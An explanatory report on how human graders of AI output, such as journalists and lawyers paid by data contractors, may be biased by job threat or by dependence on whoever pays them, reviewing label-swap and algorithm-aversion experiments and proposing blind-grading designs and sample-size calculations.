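# Bias in human graders whose livelihoods depend on the AI systems they judge

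## Who grades AI systems and what they stand to gain or lose

Companies that build AI systems pay people to judge what the systems produce. One of these people is Peter Valdes-Dapena, who worked as an automotive journalist for more than 20 years until his employer laid him off in 2024. He applied for full-time jobs for months, found freelance work too irregular to replace his salary, and came across Mercor, a San Francisco company that supplies AI developers with expert labour. Bindley (2026) reported in *The Newest Gig Economy* that Valdes-Dapena, at 61, was spending 20 to 30 hours a week critiquing news articles written by AI.

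Valdes-Dapena is a grader, a person who rates, ranks or corrects the output of an AI system. He also has a stake in the result. A system that writes publishable news copy could take more jobs like the one he lost, but for now part of his income comes from helping to improve it. Anyone who collects or relies on grades from people in his position has to ask whether such interests change the grades, in which direction, and by how much.

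### What the grades are for

Developers use grades to train models and to assess what models can do. Grades used in training are called human feedback, which covers people's ratings, choices and corrections. In one common method, graders choose between outputs and the developer trains a reward model on their choices. The reward model predicts which output people would prefer, and the developer uses its predictions to train another model. A grader's habits can therefore affect answers that no person graded. Judging what a system can do is called capability assessment, and it informs release, safety or policy decisions. Bias in these assessments misleads the people who read them but doesn't change the model.

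Grades come in three forms. Suppose an AI system has turned a police press release into a news article. A grader might give the article a score, say 5 out of 7. Or the grader might compare it with a reporter's version and choose the better one; the AI's win rate is the share of such comparisons in which graders prefer its output. Or the grader might use a checklist, called a rubric in the industry, and mark each item pass or fail: the most important fact comes first, every quotation matches the release, and the article names the police force. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how developers gather such data, quotes Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, as saying that its data workers select preferred outputs, evaluate outputs against a range of criteria, and try to provoke unsafe behaviour.

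A checklist leaves the grader less discretion than a score does, but the person who writes it is often a professional in the same field with the same stake.

The same expert work can be used both to evaluate AI models and to train them. Angelo (2026), in *Chief people officers—and Jamie Dimon—say AI can't learn 'human skills'*, reports that Mercor's contractors apply detailed rubrics to small tasks such as drafting a legal brief. The company's benchmark, the AI Productivity Index, draws on tasks and rubrics that its contractors help to create in medicine, law, management consulting and investment banking. OpenAI's GPT-5, since superseded, led the index in January 2026 with 64.2%, which Mercor judged to be short of what autonomous work requires. By November the company was offering a similar service to businesses in general. Riley (2026), in *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation*, reports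 that Mercor builds a benchmark around a customer's own standards and then trains the model further. Mercor therefore has its own interest in models falling somewhat short, because its training services are meant to fix the shortfall.

### The expert workforce in 2026

Professionals came to this work fairly recently. *Decoding Alignment* recounts that researchers on one influential project, published in 2022, hired mainly US workers from MTurk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, and selected the most prolific. More than 70% of the graders had a degree, but the researchers didn't hire them for their occupations, as recruiters do in 2026. Malone (2026), in *AI companies are paying white-collar experts to train LLMs*, lists the professionals' tasks as reviewing AI-generated work, evaluating a model's answers, and demonstrating how an expert approaches a problem.

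Developers mostly reach these experts through intermediaries. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) names Mercor, Surge, Outlier, DataAnnotation and Micro1 among the main ones. Investors valued Surge AI at $25 billion in 2025, according to Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026), and Mercor at $20 billion in November 2026. Mercor claims a network of more than 5 million experts, but it hired about 30,000 contractors in 2025, about 80% of them in the United States.

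Mercor's accounts give a better idea of the volume of work. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”* (茄子, 2026) relayed figures that the news site The Information took from a financial document. According to these figures, Mercor had revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026. About 91% of it came from developers of AI models, and about two-thirds, or roughly $400 million, went to contractors. If the average rate of $86 an hour that Mercor advertised in January still held, that paid for nearly five million hours of work.

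Advertised rates for AI training work vary widely. Recruiters were offering attorneys $400 an hour in October, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), while Angelo found Mercor listings for bilingual experts at $10. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card*, which a job board compiles from the platforms' public listings, compared rates on 4 December 2026 for US-based work in law, medicine and finance. Surge AI advertised $300 an hour and Volga Partners $24. Actual earnings also depend on whether there is any work that week. Tangermann, in *Tech Startup Hiring Desperate Unemployed People to Teach AI*, noted that Mercor dismissed thousands of data labellers in 2025 and then offered them a similar project for considerably less. Josh Dzieza spoke to dozens of workers for a feature in The Verge, and Longreads described the labour he found as low-paying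 and precarious.

According to Bianet, the people who take this work include professionals facing layoffs, underemployed writers, full-time employees who want extra income, and people with new advanced degrees who cannot find a post. Reuters Institute's *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them* profiles four journalists who took it. Darius Osborne could not get a staff job in a newsroom after university and labels data for Meta, which pays him enough to keep freelancing. Khaleda Khan searched for months before joining xAI to correct its chatbot, Grok. Bisma Farooq in India needed to pay her bills. Bettina Blass in Germany had seen her writing assignments decline, which she attributed to AI. Khan and Osborne earned more from the work than they had from journalism, while Farooq and Blass usually earned more from journalism.

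Many graders have thought about whether they are training AI to replace people. The largest survey on this, Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, found that 36% of 160 US data workers believed they were training AI to replace their own jobs and 52% believed they were training it to replace other people's. The sample is small, a union helped run the survey, and the median wage was $15 an hour, so the figures may not carry over to lawyers paid $400 an hour. But in interviews, some better-paid graders also see other people's jobs as more at risk than their own. Sara Kubik, an attorney who grades for Mercor in slow months, told Bindley that she does not expect AI to replace lawyers but is less sure about some legal assistants.

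Kubik also said the work had "taught me the limitations of AI", and Osborne came away with much the same impression. They may well be right, since they see far more failures than most users do. But the belief is also comforting to someone whose profession is at risk, and an interview cannot show how much of it comes from evidence and how much from comfort. These accounts also come only from people who agreed to do the work. Professionals who object to AI most strongly have presumably turned it down, so paid graders may be less opposed to AI than their professions as a whole.

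### The stakes

A threatened grader is one whose work the system could take over, and an invested grader is one whose income or shareholding depends on the system or its developer. The table lists what four kinds of grader could gain or lose. These are inferences from the graders' positions, not observations of their behavior.

| Grader | What a high grade could bring | What a low grade could bring |
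|---|---|---|
| Displaced professional | More evidence that employers can do without the profession; perhaps a better tool for freelance work | Support for hiring people again, and for the worth of the grader's own skill |
| Contract grader | An earlier end to grading work in that field, and later a stronger competitor | More work, since the model still has something to learn; trouble with reviewers if the grade looks too harsh |
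| Developer's employee | A release on schedule, credit for the team and a higher share price; perhaps automation of the employee's own job | Delay and friction with colleagues; protection from blame if the model later fails |
| Outside evaluator whom a developer pays | A satisfied client and a better chance of the next contract; damage to the evaluator's name if the model later fails | A reputation for independence; a risk of losing the client or access to its models |

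What a contract grader stands to gain or lose depends heavily on the terms of the job. On some projects, the client pays for failing grades because it wants "stumpers", prompts that make the model fail. As models improve, stumpers take longer to find and the work becomes scarce. A grader on an ordinary hourly contract gets the same pay for giving a 3 as for giving a 7. A developer's employees are in a different position because their employer may ask them directly, in staff surveys, what its models can do.

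The stakes also differ in who bears them, since an hourly wage goes to one person this week, while the loss of a profession falls on everyone in it over years. A single grade hardly affects that loss. Valdes-Dapena reasoned this way about the job as a whole, asking, "If I were to stop doing this, would that stop it?" He thought it would not. A harsh mark will not save journalism either, so a grader who considered only their own advantage would have little reason to give one. They might still do so out of resentment or professional pride.

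One person can have interests on both sides. *Translators as Invisible Teachers of AI* (2026) describes translators as users of AI, its teachers, the people it replaces, and suppliers of the new human text that future models will need. A translator who grades machine translation might want the system to be good enough to speed up the work but not so good that clients stop hiring translators. In *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (2026), an ethnographic study, one expert who worked with a chatbot built to train novice consultants said of it, "you're trying to take my job", while "giving it all my tips and tricks". Most of the experts in that study were confident that the system could not replicate all of their work. A programmer who holds shares in an AI developer also has conflicting interests, because the same news can raise the value of the shares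 and threaten the programmer's salary.

The balance can also shift quickly. For six months, Khan earned her income from xAI while wondering whether she was helping to make her own replacement. When the company did not renew her contract, she became a freelancer competing with AI. Her expertise was the same, but AI no longer supported her income and only threatened it. A form that records only a grader's occupation would miss this change.

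### Four reasons for a low grade

Suppose a journalist gives an AI-written article 4 out of 10. The grade can be broken down roughly like this:

*grade given = grade deserved − severity − source bias − deliberate reduction*

The journalist's form would show a 4 in each of four cases. The article may deserve a 4 because it buries the news and invents a quotation. Or it may deserve a 7, but the journalist takes three points off everything, including work by interns and colleagues. This is severity, or how harshly a grader marks regardless of who made the work. The article may also deserve a 7, and the journalist would have given it a 7 had a colleague written it, but thinks less of it because a machine wrote it. This is source bias, the change in a grade caused by believing that a machine rather than a person made the work, when the quality is the same. Or the journalist may privately think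 the article is worth a 7 and deliberately write down a 4, though none of the graders quoted above describes doing this.

Severity and source bias can also raise marks, when a grader is lenient or impressed by machines. The terms are also less separate than the subtraction makes them look. A journalist who believes that a machine wrote an article may check every fact in it and find an error, then miss the same error in a colleague's piece. The machine's article gets a fair mark, but the comparison is unfair because the journalist didn't check both pieces equally closely.

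Varying what graders know about the source helps distinguish these causes. In blind grading, graders are not told who or what made the work. In open-label grading, they see the true source. In swapped-label grading, an experimental condition, they see machine work labeled as human and human work labeled as machine-made. If similar groups of graders give an AI article 7 when blind and 5 with its true label, the two-point difference comes from knowing the source, because the text is the same. If a reporter's article also drops from 7 to 5 when it carries an AI label, nothing peculiar to machine prose can explain the drop. Having the same person grade human work as well shows whether they are severe in general. Comparing scores across labels cannot distinguish a sincere low opinion of machine work from a deliberate reduction, since both appear when graders see the AI label and fade when they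 cannot tell the source.

Most paid grading is in effect open-label, meaning that graders know AI produced the work. Valdes-Dapena, for example, knows this about every article he critiques. If that knowledge leads him to take a point off each article, his marks look the same as those of a severe grader with no prejudice. When he instead chooses between two AI articles, a penalty that applies equally to both doesn't affect his choice.

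Comparing professionals' grades with the public's does not separate the effect of having a livelihood at stake from the effect of expertise. Suppose lawyers give an AI system's legal memo an average of 5 and members of the public give it 7. The lawyers have more to lose, but they also know when a cited case does not support the argument. Blass made a similar point about her own trade. Her job was to write rules for a tool that turns press releases into news, and the rules had to cover the inverted pyramid, the convention of putting the most important facts first. A reader who has never heard of the convention may not mark an article down for ignoring it. Expertise and stake tend to go together because lawyers learned to spot bad citations by doing the work they could lose. Separating the two would require graders with a lawyer's knowledge and no practice to protect. Retired lawyers come close,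 although some will still be loyal to the profession.

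## Which direction of bias to expect

People with no job or money at stake also treat machine work differently from human work. If a grader whose job is threatened takes two points off an AI-written article, a grader with nothing at stake might have taken off one of them, and only the other would come from the threat. The general reaction can go in either direction, and psychologists have a name for each. Algorithm aversion is a preference for human judgement or work even when an algorithm's is as good or better. Algorithm appreciation is giving the same advice or work more weight when it is said to come from an algorithm.

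### People with nothing at stake

The best-known experiments on aversion are in *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015). In the first of its five studies, 361 people played business school admissions officers and forecast how well real past students had done, using data such as test scores and interview ratings. Before the forecasts that counted, one group watched a statistical model make 15 forecasts and saw how far off each one was. A second group made 15 forecasts themselves and got the same feedback, a third saw both sets of results, and a control group saw neither. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine a bonus of up to $10.

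The model was the better bet in every study. Human forecasts had 15–29% more error than the model's in the business school task, and 90–97% more in the task of ranking US states by airline passengers. Yet people who had watched the model were less likely to bet on it than people who had not. Across the five studies, 741 people saw both the human's and the model's results. The model did better in the results that 83% of them saw, but all 741, taken as a group, were still among the least likely to choose it.

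The participants' confidence ratings suggest why. In the first study, confidence in the model averaged 3.04 out of 5 in the control group and 2.49 among people who had watched only the model. Participants' confidence in themselves averaged 2.70 in the control group and 2.47 among people who had seen only their own errors, which were larger than the model's, but that difference could be due to chance.

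Graders are employed to find errors, so this evidence suggests that someone who corrects a model's articles all week would lose faith in it faster than in a colleague who made the same mistakes. But Dietvorst and colleagues measured which forecaster people would bet on, and a grader who distrusts a model in general can still recognise when it has written a good paragraph.

People who haven't watched an algorithm fail often favor it. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, asked 202 people to guess a person's weight from a photograph, gave them all the same advice, and let them guess again. The advice was 163 pounds, one pound below the true weight. Some participants read that it came from other people and the rest that it came from an algorithm. The researchers then calculated how far each person had moved:

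*weight on advice = (final guess − first guess) ÷ (advice − first guess)*

Someone who guesses 143 pounds, is told 163 and settles on 153 has moved halfway, so the weight is 0.5. The average weight was 0.45 for the algorithm's advice and 0.30 for other people's. The gap was similar when participants forecast the chart positions of pop songs (0.37 and 0.21) and when they predicted romantic attraction (0.38 and 0.26). Logg and colleagues also asked 119 academic researchers to predict the attraction result, and on average they expected aversion to the algorithm.

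These findings are compatible. Logg and colleagues point out that Dietvorst's participants also preferred the model, or had no preference, before they saw it make mistakes.

Both teams also compared how willing people were to choose an algorithm over a stranger's judgment and over their own. The second choice is closer to a threatened grader's position. Comparing separate studies, Dietvorst and colleagues noticed that people bet on the model more readily when the alternative was a stranger's forecasts than when it was their own. They suggested that aversion to algorithms "may be more pronounced among those whose forecasts the algorithm threatens to replace". Logg and colleagues tested the same difference within one experiment on 403 people, in which 88% chose the algorithm over another participant's estimate and 66% chose it over their own.

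People who chose between the algorithm's estimate and their own had only slightly less confidence in the algorithm (an average of 3.72 out of 5) than people who chose between the algorithm's estimate and a stranger's (3.80). But they had more confidence in their own estimate (2.86) than the other group had in the stranger's (2.53). No one could lose more than a dollar by choosing badly, so the result reflects self-regard and is weak evidence about the effects of fear for a livelihood.

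Logg and colleagues then compared 301 online participants with 70 people who worked in US national security. Everyone guessed the weight in the photograph and estimated the probability of three events, such as the United Kingdom starting the formal process of leaving the European Union before July 2017. The online participants again gave more weight to advice from the algorithm than to advice from people. The professionals gave little weight to either, and when the advice came from an algorithm, their forecasts were less accurate than the online participants'.

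The professionals discounted advice from humans as well as from the algorithm, which looks more like general severity than prejudice against machines. Comparing only how the two groups used the algorithm would hide this. The groups also differed in much besides expertise (67 of the 70 professionals were men), and the task put no one's job at risk.

### Averages across hundreds of experiments

Results from single experiments depend heavily on the task, so an average over many experiments is a better baseline. Researchers put experiments on a common scale using *d*, which here is the average score for AI work minus the average for human work, divided by the standard deviation. The standard deviation measures how widely individual scores spread. If it is 1.5 points on a seven-point scale, a *d* of −0.50 means that AI work scores 0.75 points lower than comparable human work, and a *d* of −0.21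 means about 0.3 points lower. The two sets of scores overlap heavily in both cases, and a randomly chosen score for human work is higher than a randomly chosen score for AI work about 64% of the time when *d* is −0.50 and about 56% of the time when it is −0.21.

In *AI aversion or appreciation?*, Qin and colleagues (2025) combined 442 such effects from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. They found appreciation (*d* = 0.27) where people see AI as more capable than humans and see no need for personal treatment, and aversion (*d* = −0.50) where either condition fails. For example, according to MIT's account of the research, *How we really judge AI* (2025), people tend to favor AI for fraud detection but resist it for therapy and job interviews.

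A professional who grades AI in their own field may well think the system is less capable than they are. These results would then predict aversion even from someone whose job is safe, and that the aversion would fade as systems improve, provided the professional notices the improvement. The newest articles listed in Qin and colleagues' supplement date from 2022, so the results describe attitudes to older and mostly weaker systems.

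In *Not all AI is created equal*, Zehnle and colleagues (2025) analyzed 440 effects from 76,142 participants and found an average aversion to AI of *d* = −0.21. The effects varied so widely that a new study could plausibly find anything from −1.20 to 0.78. If the true effects follow a bell curve with the estimated spread, about two settings in three would produce aversion and one in three appreciation.

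Aversion has also weakened. It averaged −0.42 in studies from 2015 to 2019 and −0.12 in those from 2020 to 2023. In the recent studies, judgements of competence or performance showed no aversion (0.02), while feelings (−0.17) and behavior (−0.19) remained negative. A grader might therefore score an AI system fairly on whether its memo is correct but still mark it down on how much they like it.

Aversion depended on the human alternative too. It averaged −0.27 when the alternative was an expert and 0.01 when it was a non-expert. For professional graders, the alternative is usually an expert, and often the grader. Aversion was also about twice as large when the same people judged both the AI and the human (−0.38) as when separate groups judged them (−0.19). Qin and colleagues found a difference in the same direction. Graders who see an AI article next to a reporter's, with both sources labeled,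 may therefore be harsher on the AI than graders who see only the AI article.

### The effect of a label on identical work

Most of these experiments asked people which adviser or service they would prefer. Grading is closer to experiments in which people judge a finished piece of work and only the label changes. *Human Bias in the Face of AI* (Zhu, Weissburg and colleagues, 2024) collected 16,200 judgements from online workers in English-speaking countries. Each worker compared a human text with one by GPT-4o, Claude 2 or a small Llama model, all since superseded. The workers chose the more readable version of an encyclopedia introduction, the better summary of a news article, or the more persuasive argument. Some saw no labels, some correct labels, and some swapped labels. The table shows the results converted into the AI's win rate.

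| Task | No labels | Correct labels | Swapped labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing | 51.2% | 35.2% | 68.4% |
| Summarizing | 55.0% | 39.2% | 76.5% |
| Persuading | 51.1% | 36.3% | 68.4% |

Without labels, the AI was slightly ahead on every task. With correct labels, it lost by nearly two to one on two of the tasks and by about three to two on summaries. Anyone who relied only on the labeled results would have concluded that the models wrote worse than people.

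A reader who cannot check an AI-written summary may have reason to mark it down, because language models invent facts. But that doesn't explain the result for rephrasing, where Zhu and colleagues asked only which paragraph was easier to read. Even in the blind condition, the workers had the source in mind, because they had to guess which text was human before choosing between them. They guessed about as well as chance on two of the tasks and slightly better on summaries.

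A forced choice cannot show whether the label lowered people's opinion of the AI text or raised their opinion of the human one. Walsh's *Study gauges how people perceive AI-created content* describes an experiment by Yunhao Zhang and Renée Gosline that separated the two effects. They had professional writers and GPT-4, alone and in combination, produce advertising copy for five products and persuasive messages for five campaigns. Readers who knew nothing about the sources preferred the AI's work. Knowing the source of each piece raised readers' ratings of work with human involvement but did not change their ratings of the AI's work. The researchers called this human favoritism. It resembles the result of Logg's experiment, where people raised their estimate of themselves and left their estimate of the algorithm roughly unchanged.

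The bias to expect in paid grading depends on whether people overrate human work or underrate AI work. If they only overrate human work, a grader who scores only AI articles will mark them fairly, and the bias will appear only when those articles are compared with human ones. If they underrate AI work, every AI article will get too low a mark, with or without a human article for comparison.

The bias against AI seems more persistent for creative writing. *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) describes 16 experiments by Manav Raj, Justin Berg and Rob Seamans with 27,491 participants. People rated the same poems and stories lower when they believed that AI had written them. The researchers tried to remove this penalty by describing AI as highly capable, giving the program a name and a gender, and saying that a person had used it as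 a tool, but none of these reliably worked. Asking readers to judge coherence and logic instead of artistic merit didn't help either. The strongest explanation the researchers found was that readers considered AI writing less authentic.

That explanation doesn't depend on fear of unemployment. People whose livelihoods aren't at risk also mark down creative work by AI, so a novelist doing the same is evidence of self-interest only if the novelist marks it down more.

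Bias against AI may be weaker for technical work. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Will people embrace AI art?*, asked 102 people recruited on a Chinese campus to rate the novelty and usefulness of proposed uses for new materials. Labeling an idea as AI-generated made no significant difference to the ratings. The evidence for an absence of bias was weak for novelty and moderate for usefulness, so the experiment could have missed a small penalty. Still, together with Raj's results, it suggests that the kind of work matters more than the instructions on the form. A checklist may not remove graders' bias against AI poetry, and graders of engineering proposals may show little bias even without one.

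### Whether threat makes the penalty larger

Zhu and colleagues suspected that "human ego" explained their results, but they did not test this. Zhang and colleagues tested threat directly, on 120 people from the same campus. Each person compared 40 pairs of paintings. In each pair, one painting was labeled as the work of a company's employees and the other as the work of AI. AI tools had in fact made every painting, and other people who saw no labels had rated the two sets about equally.

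The groups differed only in a story they read beforehand. One group read that an illustration company was thinking of buying an AI model to help its artists, which would make their work easier. The other read that the company was thinking of buying the model to replace its artists, and that it would consider cutting staff if the model did well. The replacement group chose the AI's paintings less often on every question. The gap was *d* = 1.26 for which painting they preferred, 1.04 for creativity, 0.90 for delicacy and 0.48 for aesthetic value. Both groups favored the paintings labeled as human-made overall.

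These effects are large, and the experiment is fairly similar to grading a system that could take someone's job. But besides creating a sense of threat, the replacement story gave participants a reason to vote for the employees. A person who thought the AI's painting was better might have chosen the other one to protect an artist's job. If everyone had done this every time, the gap should have been similar on all four questions, which it was not, but some people may still have done it.

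The jobs in the story also belonged to other people. None of the participants were studying art, and all were paid the same whatever they chose. A working illustrator might react more strongly. But a real grader's single mark hardly affects anyone's job, whereas the story tied the participants' answers directly to a staffing decision. It would be a mistake to apply the *d* of 1.26 to professional grading.

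Factors other than threat also changed ratings in these experiments. Zhang and colleagues told another 60 people about an AI painter that had cost 500 million yuan to develop and took 30 to 40 minutes to make each picture. People rated paintings attributed to it as more creative than those attributed to ordinary AI, but less creative than those attributed to humans. They might have been rewarding effort or assuming that an expensive system was better.

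Some evidence suggests that professionals are biased when they judge something that affects their own field. In research described by Carnegie Mellon University, physicians and financial planners showed motivated bias when judging conflict-of-interest policies for their own professions. Judging a policy that restricts a doctor's outside income is very different from judging a legal memo by an AI system, but in both cases the judge has something to lose.

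The broadest evidence about threat is also the weakest. Qin and colleagues found that appreciation of AI was stronger in countries with low unemployment. Jackson Lu, a co-author, linked this to job fears, telling MIT, "If you worry about being replaced by AI, you're less likely to embrace it."

That may be true, but a comparison between countries can't establish it. The supplement shows that the researchers measured the threat to jobs by the World Bank's national unemployment rate. A student, a civil servant and a translator in the same country are therefore all treated as facing the same threat, though only the translator may have lost work to AI. In every country, people with insecure jobs could even like AI more than their neighbors do, while people in countries with high unemployment like it less on average. Countries with low unemployment also differ from the others in wealth, schooling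 and the experiments that researchers happened to run there.

Qin and colleagues examined 13 characteristics of studies and countries, so one or two could have shown a connection by chance. They also found stronger aversion in countries with more education and more internet use. Job threat may explain this too, since educated people do more of the office work that AI can now do, but it could just as easily be due to scepticism among people who know the technology well. A better test would compare people in the same occupation and country who have lost work to AI with those who have not.

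### Dependence on whoever is paying

The evidence on invested graders comes mostly from outside AI. Auditors have a similar conflict of interest because the companies they audit pay them. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, gave 139 auditors at one of the four largest US accounting firms five cases in which the accounting rules gave no clear answer. Half the auditors imagined that the company in the case had hired them, and the other half that an outside investor had. The first group approved the company's accounting 29% of the time, and the second group 21%.

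No money depended on the answers, and the auditors did not have to justify them to anyone. They also had good reason to be careful, because the consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias" and they had all recently come from Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that shut down after a conviction for obstructing justice. Even so, the name of an imaginary client seems to have affected their decisions, and years of experience made no difference to this effect.

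With so few auditors, the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to about 15 percentage points. The auditors' own valuations also leaned toward the company that had supposedly hired them, but that difference could easily have been due to chance. Dependence made the auditors who worked for the company somewhat more lenient than their colleagues, but they still rejected its accounting in most cases.

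Moore and colleagues then tested whether people know they are shading their judgement. They put 112 members of the public into groups of four, with a buyer, a seller and an agent for each, to negotiate the sale of a company. The agents first gave public opinions of what the company was worth. In one version, an agent earned 50 cents for every $1 million the price moved in the client's favor. Each agent also gave a private estimate to the experimenters, who asked for as much impartiality as possible and paid an extra $3 for an estimate within $3 million of a valuation by eight professors.

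The agents' private estimates were biased too, even though an agent who had knowingly exaggerated in public could have dropped the exaggeration in private and collected the money. Moore and colleagues concluded that participants believed their own biased assessments. If the same is true of invested graders, asking them to be honest or paying them a bonus for accuracy will not entirely solve the problem, because they already think they are being honest.

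Unlike the agents, most graders do not have an openly partisan role. A contractor paid an ordinary hourly rate has much less reason to favor one side, while a developer's employee is in a position more like the agents'.

The direction of bias also depends on what the payer wants. The auditors' imaginary client wanted approval, but a client that pays for prompts that stump the model wants it to fail, so financial dependence on that client should make graders harsher.

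### What this predicts for graders

Graders whose jobs AI threatens are expected to mark AI work lower than equally skilled people whose jobs are safe, as long as they know AI made it. The public's reaction to AI work supports this direction, but the evidence that job threat strengthens that reaction comes largely from the painting experiment, so this is a moderate expectation at most. The effect should be larger for creative work than for technical work, for questions about liking than for questions about correctness, and when human work is there for comparison. It should mostly disappear in blind grading, unless graders can recognise the AI's style.

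A fair test would have practicing and retired lawyers grade the same AI memos, with and without the AI label. If the label lowered scores as much among the retired lawyers as among the practicing ones, that would count against the idea that a threat to graders' livelihoods biases their scores.

Invested graders should lean toward the result that whoever pays them wants, which for a developer's own staff will usually be a high mark. The auditing experiment suggests that this bias is modest, and graders probably believe most of the marks it affects. A researcher could test the prediction by randomly telling some graders that the developer hired them and others that a prospective customer did. Equal pass rates between the two groups in a large experiment would count against it. So would finding that, when everyone can see which model is which, a developer's employees score their own company's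 model no higher relative to its rivals than outsiders do.

The evidence does not firmly establish which way graders who are both threatened and invested will lean, because none of these experiments put the same person under both pressures. Pay is the more immediate interest, so it probably outweighs the threat while the contract lasts, at least where the payer rewards high marks. Where pay does not depend on the marks, as in ordinary hourly work, the threat should have more influence.

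The clearest test is to compare the same person's marks before and after a change in circumstances, such as the end of Khaleda Khan's contract with xAI. Graders in her position could score the same labeled answers during the contract and again some months after it. If the payer had favored high marks, the marks should fall once the pay stops. If they stay the same, the pay probably wasn't raising them.

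## Measuring the bias and keeping graders blind

An experimenter can measure source bias by keeping the work the same and changing what graders believe about its source. Suppose a publisher wants to know whether its editors mark down articles for being AI-written. For each of 30 press releases, it collects one article by a reporter and one by an AI system. It then randomly assigns its editors to grade the articles with no labels, correct labels or swapped labels. Every editor chooses the better article in each pair, and the publisher compares the AI's win rate across the three conditions.

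Every condition must use the same texts. If the AI wrote new articles for each condition, a change in its win rate might come from differences in the writing. Researchers must also assign editors to conditions at random, because editors who dislike AI might otherwise avoid blind grading. Keeping each editor in one condition is safer, since an editor who sees true labels on some pairs and false labels on others may work out the experiment's purpose.

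### What each comparison shows

Comparing blind with open-label grading shows how much the AI's win rate would change if graders didn't know the source, but not why. Suppose the reporter's articles are slightly better in ways that only a careful reader notices, and that any mention of AI makes editors read more carefully. The AI's win rate would then fall when labels appear, even if no editor was prejudiced.

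Swapping the labels separates the two explanations. Careful editors would still prefer the reporter's articles, so the AI's win rate would again be lower than the blind rate. Prejudiced editors would prefer whichever article they thought a person had written, so the AI's win rate would be higher than the blind rate.

Comparing open-label with swapped-label grading best isolates the effect of the labels, because both groups see labels and read the same texts, and only which text carries which label differs. Comparing blind with swapped-label grading shows whether a false human label helps the AI's article as much as a true AI label hurts it. If the gain is much smaller than the loss, editors may have recognised the AI's prose and disbelieved the label.

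### An experiment on literary style

Haverals and Martin (2026), in *The Human-Authorship Halo*, ran all three conditions. Their human texts came from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style* (1947), which tells one story, about a quarrel on a bus, in 99 styles. They took 30 of these versions from Barbara Wright's English translation and had GPT-4, since superseded, rewrite the story in the same 30 styles. Then 556 people recruited online each compared five pairs and chose the version that better matched the style. The blind group saw no mention of AI in the task.

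The table shows the share of choices that went to the AI's version and the log-odds, which are the natural logarithm of the ratio of that share to the remaining share. Log-odds are zero at 50%, and shifts in log-odds are easier to add and compare than shifts in percentages.

| Condition | AI version chosen | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Blind | 55.3% | 0.21 |
| True labels | 47.8% | −0.09 |
| Swapped labels | 61.5% | 0.47 |

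Readers slightly preferred the AI's versions until labels showed which ones the AI had written. True labels lowered the odds of choosing the AI's version by about a quarter (a drop of 0.30 in log-odds). The AI's share of choices differed by 13.7 percentage points between true and swapped labels, although the texts were identical.

With three conditions, it is possible to split the 0.30 into two parts. If a label shifts choices by the same amount in either direction, then:

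*source bias = (swapped − true) ÷ 2 = (0.47 + 0.09) ÷ 2 = 0.28*

*effect of seeing any labels = (swapped + true) ÷ 2 − blind = 0.19 − 0.21 = −0.02*

Nearly all of the fall therefore came from which text carried the AI label. Participants decided faster with labels, in about 90 seconds instead of about 116, but the quicker reading doesn't seem to have favored either side.

One weakness is that the human label read "Human-written, by Queneau (transl. Wright)", while the AI label named only GPT-4, so some of the 13.7 points may reflect respect for a published author. More than two-thirds of the participants had never heard of the book, and excluding those who had didn't remove the effect, but a named author and translator can also impress people who don't know the book. Haverals and Martin found the same pattern when they repeated the experiment with the plain labels "AI-authored" and "Human-authored",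 but they used only AI models as judges in that version.

The size of the bias also varies between tasks. In the experiment by Zhu and colleagues, where online workers chose the more readable of two paragraphs, the same calculation gives a source bias of 0.69, more than twice the earlier figure. Someone who wants to correct a set of open-label grades therefore has to run the experiment on their own material.

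### Scores instead of choices

Unlike forced choices, scores can separate a penalty for AI work from favoritism toward human work, as long as some graders see no label. In *Label Over Logic?*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) asked 505 people to rate the logic of 32 comments on news stories, half of which contained a fallacy. Each person was told that the comments came from a human, from AI, from a human with AI assistance or from AI with human assistance, or was told nothing about the source. The comments were the same in all five groups.

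On a five-point scale, the fallacious comments averaged 2.40 without a label, 2.53 with the AI label and 3.35 with the human label. Compared with no label, the human label raised their ratings by almost a full point, and the AI label did not lower them. Sound comments got similar ratings whatever the label.

This pattern is more awkward for anyone who collects grades than a flat penalty would be. It suggests that graders catch errors in AI work about as well as in unlabeled work, but miss the same errors in human work. An experiment that used only good examples would have found no bias, so a test set should include flawed work from both sources.

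### How many judgements it takes

Small experiments can easily miss effects of this size. The usual standard is an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is none. For two shares *p* and *q*, the number of independent judgements needed in each condition is roughly:

*n = 7.85 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] ÷ (p − q)²*

Detecting the fall from 55.3% to 47.8% takes about 690 judgements per condition, while detecting the 13.7-point difference between true and swapped labels takes only about 200. This is another reason to include the swapped condition.

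Those figures assume that every judgement comes from a different person. A grader who dislikes one AI text will probably dislike the next, so 20 judgements from one grader carry less information than 20 from different graders. The usual correction multiplies *n* by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the number of judgements per grader and *r* is the correlation between one grader's judgements. If *r* is 0.1 and each grader makes five judgements, the 690 judgements needed become about 970, from 194 graders. If each makes 50, the total is about 4,100, from 82 graders. Extra judgements per person help less and less, and if *r* is 0.1, fewer than about 70 graders per condition would not be enough, however many judgements each made.

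Haverals and Martin had about 185 people and 925 judgements per condition, close to the first of these targets. Their published margins of error match those for 925 independent judgements, so they are probably a little too narrow, though not by enough to threaten the main result.

Few companies can recruit as many as 194 radiologists, but an experimenter with a small panel can instead assign labels at random to each item, so that every grader sees some true and some false labels. Each grader's marks are then compared with their own other marks, so their general severity cancels out. However, graders are more likely to work out what the experiment is testing.

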